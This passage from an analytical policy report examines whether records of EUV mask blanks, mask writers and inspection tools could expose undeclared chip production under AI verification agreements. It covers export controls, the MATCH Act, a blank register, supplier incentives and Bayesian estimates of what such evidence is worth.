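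The older entry for masks, 3B001.g, covers masks designed for controlled integrated circuits, so an EUV mask for an uncontrolled chip could fall outside it. The United States has since added controls specifically on EUV masks, in an interim rule that took effect on 6 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, addressed these controls in its comments on the rule (SIA, 2024).

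In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to some foreign-made chip tools. One part of the rule covers certain tools going to listed companies involved in advanced Chinese chipmaking, but it excludes masks and reticles, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This leaves control of foreign-made masks mainly to the countries that make them.

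Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its national export control list in July 2023. They include tools that inspect EUV blanks and masks, machines that coat EUV masks with their multilayer, EUV pellicles, and the equipment that makes the pellicles. Exporting a Lasertec actinic tool to China therefore requires a Japanese licence. The control on coating machines also affects a country that wants to make its own blanks.

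EU members share a control list with the same entry for EUV blanks, and a 2025 update added EUV masks and pellicles. In September 2023, the Netherlands introduced a national rule that covers certain scanners, EUV pellicles and equipment for making those pellicles. The Dutch rule matters less for the rest of the mask chain, because none of the main suppliers of blanks, mask writers or mask inspection tools is Dutch.

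Mask writers are also on the Wassenaar list. Its entry for mask-making equipment covers machines with a focused electron, ion or laser beam that meet limits on spot size and accuracy, such as a spot narrower than 65 nanometres combined with a placement error below 17 nanometres. The newest multi-beam writers are far inside those limits. Exporters can still sell listed machines under licence, and Guanshi's purchases suggest that exporting governments allow some sales.

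### Which authority holds the records

| Item | Supplier | Authority that licenses exports |
|---|---|---|
| EUV blanks | Hoya and AGC, Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) |
| EUV blanks, not yet in volume | S&S Tech, South Korea | Trade ministry |
| Multi-beam writers | NuFlare, Japan | METI |
| Multi-beam writers | IMS, Austria | Economics ministry |
| Actinic inspection | Lasertec, Japan | METI |
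| Actinic review microscope | Zeiss, Germany | Federal export control office (BAFA) |
| DUV mask inspection | KLA, United States | Bureau of Industry and Security |

Because METI covers so many of these suppliers, it could notice if one customer, or several linked customers, sought more than one of these items. Singapore's authorities will oversee some exports of mask blanks once Hoya's planned plant there opens.

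Many sales never appear in licence files. A Japanese supplier needs no export licence to sell a blank to a mask shop in Japan, and trade in these items within the EU generally needs none either. For exports to friendly countries, authorities often grant one licence for many shipments, so they may not receive an application for each. They look hardest at sales to China, where buyers are least likely to order openly. Someone seeking blanks for a hidden line would have a better chance through a buyer in a friendly country, where there is less paperwork and EUV blanks are routine.

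Licensing records also omit enquiries that suppliers turn down. Wassenaar members tell one another about some licences they have denied, but a supplier that distrusts a customer can decline to quote, and then there is no licence application to deny.

### The MATCH Act in December 2026

The MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt US-style export controls, reached the House on 2 April 2026 and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every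 year for half a century.

The Act mainly targets the DUV equipment that China can still buy. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, it will probably cover most of the DUV machines that the Netherlands does not already restrict, and it gives allies eight months to comply. Neither the House committee text nor the Senate bill as introduced names masks or blanks, but both would probably cover them.

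The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) requires controls on at least all chipmaking equipment and components specified in entries 3B001 and 3B002. EUV blanks, masks and mask writers are all in 3B001. A lawyer could question whether a blank is equipment or a component, although the list puts it under a heading for manufacturing equipment. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is clearer because it includes "materials" that already need a licence for export to a country of concern.

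Under the House text, allied governments would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, plus one possible extension of up to 60 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to equipment from countries that had not complied. Exports to China would face a presumption of denial, except to existing plants there that foreign companies own and operate. The change could be large for mask writers, which Chinese mask shops still receive, but it would be small for EUV blanks if HK01 is right that none has ever entered mainland China.

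The Act would also require a licence for servicing. The House definition is broad and includes installation, calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The restriction would make hidden EUV production harder, but it would also remove the foreign engineers most likely to notice it. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to the Chinese scanner company Shanghai Aishengna. That company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Something similar might happen to mask writers, and their makers would then know much less about how Chinese shops used them.

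The House text lets companies give the US government information in confidence, but only for its reviews of which equipment and plants to control. It does not require suppliers to report individual sales or suspicious enquiries. The Dutch government thinks the Act goes too far and would hurt European industry, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). This objection matters because any reporting scheme would need the willing cooperation of the same allied governments and suppliers.

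### What the verification papers propose

Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements pay much more attention to chips than to masks. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy classifies the measures in eight proposals, of which six include tracking chip production and three include inspecting fabs. Two of those three, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), also include registering where chips are and using financial intelligence.

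None of the taxonomy's categories concerns masks, blanks or mask tools. The categories are broad, since the 2025 paper alone lists up to a hundred measures, so a brief mention of masks could be hidden in one of them. Of the eight, only the register proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues clearly includes EUV masks and blanks.

The omission makes sense if hidden fabs are impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that plants able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to hide today, and that this will probably remain true in the coming years. They expect this argument to weaken as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Masks would be a natural addition to the chipmaking equipment they suggest tracking.

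Their figures on chips also show how hard it is to account for every item from public information. They cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. That leaves 4.5 million, or 22 per cent, although they think much of this remainder can also be traced. Blanks should be easier to track because far fewer exist and nearly all come from two companies. But a hidden line needs only a few dozen blanks, so the accounting also has to be much more accurate.

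### A register of blanks

An agreement could require suppliers to engrave a serial number in the glass of each EUV blank and report each sale to an inspectorate. Mask shops would declare themselves and report what became of every plate they received. Suppliers would also report enquiries that they refused, with the buyer's name and the grade and quantity requested. The International Atomic Energy Agency has collected companies' reports of suspicious enquiries since the discovery of the Khan network. A buyer whom Hoya refuses is likely to try AGC next, and perhaps S&S Tech, and the inspectorate would see all of these requests even if each company saw only its own.

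For each mask shop, the inspectorate could then calculate

M = S₀ + R − P − X − S₁

where M is the number of missing blanks, S₀ is the stock at the start of the year, R is the number received, P is the number made into usable masks, X is the number scrapped with proof, and S₁ is the stock at the end.

Suppose that suppliers ship 5,000 blanks a year and that the mask shops cannot account for 2 per cent of them. The 100 missing blanks would be enough to supply the example line with one design, which needs 54, or 67 with a worse mask shop, so the inspectorate could not rule out such a line. To rule it out, the missing share would have to be below about 1 per cent (54 / 5,000 = 1.08 per cent). At the earlier estimate of 15,000 blanks a year worldwide, 2 per cent would be 300 blanks, and the missing share would have to be below about 0.4 per cent.

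Many missing blanks would not prove diversion, since shops might lose track of broken plates and test masks. If the normal loss were known to be 100 a year and varied only by chance, the count would usually fall between about 80 and 120, and a diversion of 54 would be obvious. But if the normal loss varied between 1 and 3 per cent, or 50 and 150 blanks, a diversion of 54 could easily go unnoticed. Requiring shops to keep every scrapped plate until an inspector had seen it would reduce both the normal loss and its variation.

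Blanks can be counted one by one, so they are easier to account for than nuclear material, which plants often handle as liquids or powders and can measure only approximately. Inspectors also need to check only a sample. Suppose a shop claims to have 1,000 plates in stock and scrap but has secretly sent 54 of them away. An inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see the plates has about a 94 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.946⁵⁰). If ten such shops each sent away five or six plates, inspectors would have to check about 50 plates at each shop, or 500 altogether, for a similar chance.

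The shop might show the inspector a substitute. The inspector would easily spot a clear glass plate with a forged number, and could use a portable X-ray instrument to confirm that a plate contains molybdenum. But a state that can coat its own plates could make a crude copy that passes both tests. For doubtful scrap, inspectors could strip off the absorber, scan the multilayer with an actinic blank inspector, and compare the defects with the supplier's original map. This would be slow and expensive, but only a few plates would need it.

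The register's biggest gap would be the blanks that already existed when it began. Suppliers have sold EUV blanks for years, and mask shops have had no duty to record what became of each one. A country that expected an agreement could set aside 54 blanks beforehand and declare the rest. Inspectors could use the suppliers' old sales records to estimate how many blanks should exist, but because past losses are unknown, the estimate would probably be too uncertain to reveal a stockpile that small. The register would become more useful as the stockpile ran out and the hidden line needed masks for new designs.

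Tools are simpler to count. There are perhaps a few hundred multi-beam writers and actinic inspection tools in the world, so inspectors could visit every declared machine. The count would not help them find a line that used an older variable-shaped-beam writer.

### Secrecy and suppliers' incentives

Chipmakers would object to such a register because blank purchases reveal a lot about their business. A competitor that learned how many blanks a plant had bought for a chip, and guessed how many copies of each mask it kept, could estimate the plant's mask yield. A sudden rise in orders might also reveal a new product long before its launch.

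Matching coded serial numbers would reduce the commercial risk. Suppliers and mask shops would turn each serial number into a code using a shared secret key that the inspectorate did not have. The inspectorate could then compare the two sets of codes and ask only about plates that failed to match. Some risk would remain, because the inspectorate would still learn how many blanks each shop used and inspectors would need access to the plates.

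Blank suppliers have fairly good reasons to turn away a suspicious buyer, since they are short of capacity and could lose a licence or a major customer in a scandal. They have less reason to report the enquiry, because reporting brings in no money and may offend a customer who turns out to be innocent.

Toolmakers may have more to lose from reporting. According to the Hindustan Times article, China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share at Applied Materials and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The article gives no figures for NuFlare, IMS or Lasertec, but a mask-tool maker that reported its Chinese customers might lose orders to rivals that did not.

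A reporting duty that applied to every supplier would remove most of that disadvantage, but it would work badly if only some countries adopted it. Industry commenters warned the US agency in 2023 that unilateral controls encourage foreign companies to avoid American products, and customers could likewise prefer suppliers that did not have to report. For mask blanks, this risk is small as long as Japan takes part, because Hoya and AGC have few competitors. A third supplier in a country outside the agreement would increase it.

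### Masks from a declared shop

The blank register could fail to reveal an undeclared scanner even if every plate is accounted for. A declared mask shop could buy blanks openly, make good masks, and send them to the scanner. All the blanks would appear in the balance as usable masks, so M would be zero.

A merchant mask shop might not know that masks were for an undeclared fab, because a design company could say they were for a declared one. Masks for a home-built scanner might look odd, because scanners use marks on the mask to align it, and a new machine's marks might differ from ASML's. Masks for a diverted ASML scanner would look normal.

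A chipmaker with its own mask shop and declared scanners would have an even easier route. If its hidden line printed the same chip as its declared one, it would need no new design and could order an extra copy of each mask as a spare, which would take about 27 blanks in the earlier example. If the scanners were close enough, the two lines could share masks, because each mask spends only part of the month in a scanner. The hidden line would then use no extra blanks until the masks wore out.

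The register would therefore have to track finished masks as well as blanks. The mask shop would report which fab received each mask, and the fab would show from its scanner logs that a declared machine had used it. Spare copies may sit unused for months, so inspectors would have to check that they were in storage. Seals on the storage boxes or cameras at the mask store could show whether a mask had left the building. These checks would reveal how many designs a fab prints and how often, information that chipmakers would guard more closely than their blank orders.

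## Is the mask evidence independent of the scanner and harder to hide?

Tracking blanks and masks is worth the trouble only if it can reveal a scanner that the scanner register has missed. The argument that it can has five premises:

1. EUV production needs mask blanks, mask writers and inspection tools.
2. These items have little other use.
3. Few firms sell them.
4. Those firms' records do not depend on anyone detecting the scanner.
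5. The items are harder to hide than a scanner.

Each premise needs some qualification, and the last is false as stated. The argument can still hold, because a clue that is easy to hide is still useful if hiding it takes a separate effort.

### Need, other uses and sellers

Only the masks themselves are strictly necessary. An operator could coat its own blanks, draw the patterns on an older VSB writer, and check the masks with DUV tools and test wafers. But each substitute reduces output, and an operator avoiding every suspicious order would have to accept all three losses at once. If each substitute cut the number of good chips by 40 per cent, about 22 per cent would remain (0.6³).

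That would ruin a commercial chipmaker, but a state that wanted chips at almost any price might accept the waste. The earlier example line prints about seven million large chips a year before losses, and 22 per cent of those is 1.5 million. The substitutes get worse as patterns get denser, so the premise is closer to true for a 3-nanometre line than for a 7-nanometre one.

DUV mask shops also buy multi-beam writers, and EUV blanks have some use in research, so an order for either is weaker evidence of undeclared EUV lithography. The details of the order can make it somewhat stronger. Innocent buyers sometimes publicise their purchases, as Tekscend Photomask did with a press release that quoted an IMS executive on the new writer in Dresden. Many stay quiet, though, so silence about a purchase is only slightly suspicious.

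The type of buyer is a better guide. Lasertec says its A300 inspector can check masks while a mask shop is making them, or at a wafer fab when they arrive and periodically afterwards. The faster A200HiT is for fabs. A laboratory might buy an inspector to study masks, but a fab without an EUV scanner has no EUV masks in use. An order for an A200HiT from a fab with no declared EUV scanner would therefore be among the strongest signs of undeclared EUV lithography that mask suppliers could provide.

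Few firms sell these items. Lasertec, for example, describes some of its inspection systems as one of a kind. A country shut out of this market can try to build the tools itself. IMS Nanofabrication took about six years to bring its mask writer from a proof of concept in 2010 to regular sales in 2016, with Intel, TSMC and two mask makers as partners. A latecomer would know the design works but would probably lack such partners, so six years is a reasonable guess for it too.

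The small number of sellers makes records easy to collect, but it gives masks no advantage over scanners, which have only one seller. Any advantage would have to come from mask records being separate from scanner records. Hoya records the same shipments whether or not ASML has lost a machine or anyone suspects an undeclared scanner. Separate records do not guarantee independent evidence, though, because one intermediary might buy both the scanner and the blanks, and a state that makes its own masks leaves nothing in Hoya's records.

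### Hiding a scanner and hiding a box of blanks

An ASML scanner is very hard to move without anyone noticing. According to AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel*, the first High NA machine travelled in 250 crates and 13 truck-sized containers. It stands three storeys tall once assembled, and Intel had to build a taller extension to its fab. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* says it weighs about 330,000 pounds, or 150 tonnes. The smaller standard model is usually said to weigh 180 tons, so the two weights probably do not cover the same parts.

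Mask equipment is much smaller than a scanner. The makers of multi-beam writers do not seem to publish dimensions, but JEOL's *JBX-A9 Series Electron Beam Lithography System* gives them for a research tool that draws with a single electron beam and accepts mask plates. That tool would fit in a large room. The blanks for the example line contain about eight litres of glass and weigh 17 kilograms without packaging. The High NA scanner weighs nearly 9,000 times as much.

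| Item | Size and weight | Power | Work by the maker's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | School bus, 180 tons (standard); three storeys, about 150 tonnes (High NA) | About 1 megawatt (a common estimate) | Installation and constant upkeep |
| Mask writer | 7.4 × 5.3 × 2.7 metres (the research tool from JEOL) | 5 kilovolt-amperes (the same tool) | Installation, repairs, and a new beam-control chip every few years |
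| Actinic pattern inspector | No published figure | 18 kilowatts for the light source alone | Installation, then work on the light source and mirrors |
| 54 mask blanks | 17 kilograms, about 8 litres | None | None |

The makers publish no staffing figures, so the last column describes the work instead. An actinic inspector probably needs the most attention of the mask tools. Conventional light sources for this job run for less than two weeks, according to an abstract by TSMC engineers published by the optics society SPIE. TSMC's spinning-tin source lasts longer, but a crude home-made one might need attention every few days.

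An installed scanner is much less conspicuous than its size suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how visible data centres of different sizes are to outsiders. At about a megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A satellite-image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. One scanner's cooling plant would look just as ordinary. The fab around it is a large building that uses a lot of power, but the same is true of fabs that have only DUV scanners, and China has many of those.

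An investigator searching buildings would have more trouble finding the mask equipment than the scanner, because blanks fit in a cupboard and a mask writer looks the same whether it is writing an EUV or a DUV mask.

The purchase of mask supplies is harder to hide than the supplies themselves. A buyer can hide a box of blanks but cannot remove the order from Hoya's books or make a salesman forget an odd enquiry. A diverted scanner leaves a weaker record of this kind, because ASML sold it legitimately to another customer, perhaps years earlier, and only the single move is suspicious. A home-built scanner involves no sale. Mask supplies can leave new traces for years, through reorders of blanks and service visits to the tools.

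Some suppliers can still service equipment in China. The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool* reports that the Netherlands and Japan have resisted banning their engineers from maintaining equipment already there, as US companies are banned from doing. Engineers from Japan's NuFlare or Lasertec could therefore still see things that KLA's engineers no longer can.

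Mask purchases can be worth watching even if they are easier to hide than scanners. Suppose that someone would notice a scanner's move 60 per cent of the time and a single bulk order for blanks 20 per cent of the time. If the two detections are independent, the chance that someone notices at least one is 68 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.8). With one blank order a year for three years, it is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.8³). But if investigators caught the mask orders only of programmes whose scanners they had already found, the chance would stay at 60 per cent.

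### Four cases

Mask evidence is most independent of scanner evidence when a hidden line uses a diverted ASML machine and imports its masks or blanks. ASML would have to learn that a machine had moved, while Hoya or AGC would have to notice an unusual customer. Disconnecting the scanner from ASML's network would not hide an order placed with a supplier in Tokyo. The evidence is less independent if one party supplies both the scanner and the blanks. A chipmaker that passed on a decommissioned scanner could also pass on 54 blanks from its own stock, and neither ASML nor Hoya would necessarily see anything unusual. But if an intermediary handled both, investigators who caught it with the blanks might also find records of the scanner.

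If a country builds its own scanner and makes its own masks, ASML's count of its scanners will show none missing, Hoya will have no order for mask blanks, and one security service will protect the whole programme. The mask evidence may still be partly independent because people on different teams can leak separately. Reuters reported that teams in Shenzhen did not know what other teams were doing. If a separate team made the masks, its members could say little about the scanner, but they could reveal their own work even if the scanner team stayed quiet.

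A declared research laboratory will order mask blanks, and perhaps a mask inspection tool, even when there is no hidden production line. A state could order a hidden line's blanks in the laboratory's name. It would still have to hide the scanner and the blanks separately, so the mask evidence would remain independent, but it would be weak because an investigator could not tell the line's order from the laboratory's.

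In the last case, a declared mask shop supplies a hidden scanner. Its accounts of mask blanks would balance, so inspectors would have to check its masks against the exposure logs of the declared scanners. The mask evidence would then depend on scanner records. A company that owned the shop, the declared scanners and the hidden one could falsify the shop's reports and the logs together. ASML's online monitoring might provide a second copy of the logs, if it records which mask is in use.

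### A state that can build both

Home-made masks make the mask evidence less independent of the scanner, because a strong domestic EUV programme can both produce the scanner and remove the need to import masks. Many of the skills needed to build a scanner also help in building an actinic inspector, but few help with the electron optics of a multi-beam writer. However, the multi-beam writer is the tool a hidden line can most easily do without, because China already has imported VSB writers.

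Hiding the mask evidence depends at least as much on planning as on skill. A scanner is useless without masks, so a government that pays for a secret scanner has a strong reason to pay for mask tools too. The mask tools may be ready first, perhaps by about 2032, when a fully functional scanner could still be years away. By the time the scanner printed its first useful chips, foreign suppliers might have no mask-tool orders to report.

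Foreign suppliers of mask blanks would have their best chance of noticing an undeclared programme early, while it was still learning to coat its own blanks. Its engineers would want good foreign blanks for comparison, and for testing the scanner without having to work out whether the scanner or the mask had caused a flaw. These orders would be small and would look like orders for research.

A Chinese firm that made EUV blanks in volume would itself be a clue, because its only declared customers in China would be laboratories. Outsiders would have far more trouble detecting its factory than an order at Hoya, but the state would have to hide the factory too, along with its coating machines and staff.

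### What one sign is worth

Suppose that an investigator puts the chance of a hidden scanner in some country at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. A suspicious order for mask supplies comes to light with probability 0.6 if there is a hidden scanner and 0.1 if there is none. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has data on how often hidden lines or innocent buyers place such orders. By Bayes' rule,

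odds after = odds before × P(sign | scanner) / P(sign | no scanner)

where P(sign | scanner) is the probability of the sign if there is a scanner. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The odds rise to 6 to 19, which is a probability of 24 per cent (6 / 25). If no order comes to light, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44, and the probability falls to 2.3 per cent.

If the country can mostly supply itself, a hidden scanner produces a sign with probability 0.15 instead of 0.6. The sign would then raise the estimate only to 7.3 per cent, and its absence would lower it only to 4.7 per cent. The table gives two other ways the evidence can weaken.

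| Situation | P(sign) with a scanner | P(sign) without | Estimate after a sign | Estimate after no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports needed, good records | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Mostly domestic supply | 0.15 | 0.1 | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| Imports needed, poor records | 0.15 | 0.025 | 24% | 4.4% |
| Imports needed, active open research | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.3% | 3.4% |

Domestic supply and poor records both make a hidden line less likely to produce a sign, but only domestic supply makes the signs that investigators do see less informative. With poor records, investigators see only a quarter of the suspicious orders, but they miss guilty and innocent ones at the same rate, so an order they do see is as informative as before. Seeing none means little. With domestic supply, the hidden line places fewer orders while innocent buyers place as many as before, so most of the orders investigators see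 are innocent. Better reporting by suppliers would fix poor records but would not help with domestic supply.

Open research also makes foreign orders weaker evidence of a hidden line, because the line still orders from abroad but laboratories do too. Investigators could partly correct for this by counting only orders that a laboratory is unlikely to place, such as large quantities of low-defect blanks or an inspection tool designed for fabs.

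### When two signs multiply

With a second sign of the same strength, such as an order for an actinic inspector after an order for blanks, it is tempting to multiply the ratios. Six times six is 36, which would raise the estimate from 5 to 65 per cent. The general rule for two signs, A and B, is

P(A and B | scanner) = P(A | scanner) × P(B | scanner and A)

and likewise for no scanner. The ratios multiply only if A makes B no more or less likely once we know whether there is a scanner. This is what it means for two signs to be independent given the truth. The signs may still tend to occur together because a hidden scanner causes both, and that is exactly why they are evidence.

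The two signs may not be independent, because a laboratory that orders blanks for a new experiment may well order an inspection tool for the same experiment. Suppose that, once blanks have been ordered, the chance of an order for an inspection tool is 50 per cent without a hidden scanner, instead of 10 per cent, and 80 per cent with one. The two orders together then have a likelihood ratio of (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 9.6, and the estimate rises to 34 per cent. If both signs came from one informant who had made up the whole story, the second would add nothing, and the estimate would stay at 24 per cent.

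Signs from the scanner and from masks are usually less closely linked than this. A power cut might interrupt ASML's connection to a machine, and a laboratory might order unusual blanks for innocent reasons, but one event is no reason to expect the other. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that combining independent methods makes investigators more likely to find hidden data centres. This independence is the main benefit of watching masks for signs of a diverted scanner.

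The signs can also be linked through the skill of the people hiding them. Suppose half of hidden programmes are careless and leave each sign with probability 0.9, while half are careful and leave each with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but both signs appear 45 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if the signs were independent. Seeing both would raise the estimate to 70 per cent, slightly more than multiplication suggests. Both signs are absent 25 per cent of the time instead of 16, so finding neither would lower the estimate only to 1.6 per cent, rather than the 1.0 per cent given by multiplication.

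### False alarms

Even with a likelihood ratio of 6, most alarms will be false if hidden lines are rare. If inspectors watch 20 countries without declared scanners, and each has a 1 per cent chance of hiding one, they should expect about two alarms from innocent countries (19.8 × 0.1) and 0.12 from a guilty one. Only one alarm in 17 or 18 would be real. If an agreement treated an unexplained order as proof of a violation, most of the countries accused would be innocent, and countries might stop cooperating.

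One advantage of mask alarms is that investigators can follow them up. The American suspicion about ASML came with no public details to check, but a suspicious order has a seller, a date, a quantity and, for blanks, identifiable plates that inspectors can ask the buyer to produce.

Suppose an innocent buyer could account for its plates 95 per cent of the time, and the operator of a hidden line could do so 20 per cent of the time, perhaps by showing a spare set. Failure to account for them then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 in favour of a hidden line. Starting from 5 per cent, the order and the failed check together raise the estimate to about 83 per cent. If the buyer accounts for the plates, the estimate is about 6 per cent. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the order and the check is reasonable because an innocent buyer's reasons for ordering blanks have little to do with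 whether it loses them.

If the starting estimate is 1 per cent, the same two findings raise it to only 49 per cent, so inspectors would want to visit the buyer's premises before accusing anyone. All of this assumes that inspectors have a right to see the plates. Without that right, a refusal is ambiguous, because an honest chipmaker may also refuse in order to protect its designs.

### Finding nothing

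Finding no mask signs lowers the chance of a diverted ASML machine, which needs imported blanks, much more than that of a home-built scanner with mostly domestic supply. For example, the 5 per cent can be split into 2 per cent for a diverted machine and 3 per cent for a home-built one, with the probability of a sign set at 0.6 for the diverted machine, 0.15 for the home-built one and 0.1 with no scanner. If investigators then find nothing, the chance of a diverted machine falls to 0.9 per cent, while that of a home-built scanner falls only to 2.9 per cent.

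The total is then 3.8 per cent, and about three-quarters of it comes from the kind of scanner that mask suppliers are least likely to notice. Asking Hoya more questions would change little, so investigators would do better to look for a domestic blank factory or people who have worked in one.

Each further year without a sign is weaker evidence than the first, because a line that began with a stockpile of blanks, or that never changes its chip, may place no orders in any of those years. For such a line, the later years add almost nothing. An investigator who treated five such years as independent would cut the estimate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent (a factor of 0.44 each year) and become far too confident.

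The absence of reports is also useful evidence only if it comes from people who were looking. Under an agreement, Hoya and AGC could confirm each year that they had accounted for every plate and had refused no unusual buyers. No agreement requires this today, and suppliers have little reason to publicise odd enquiries. The lack of public reports of suspicious blank orders from China should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether undeclared EUV lithography exists there.
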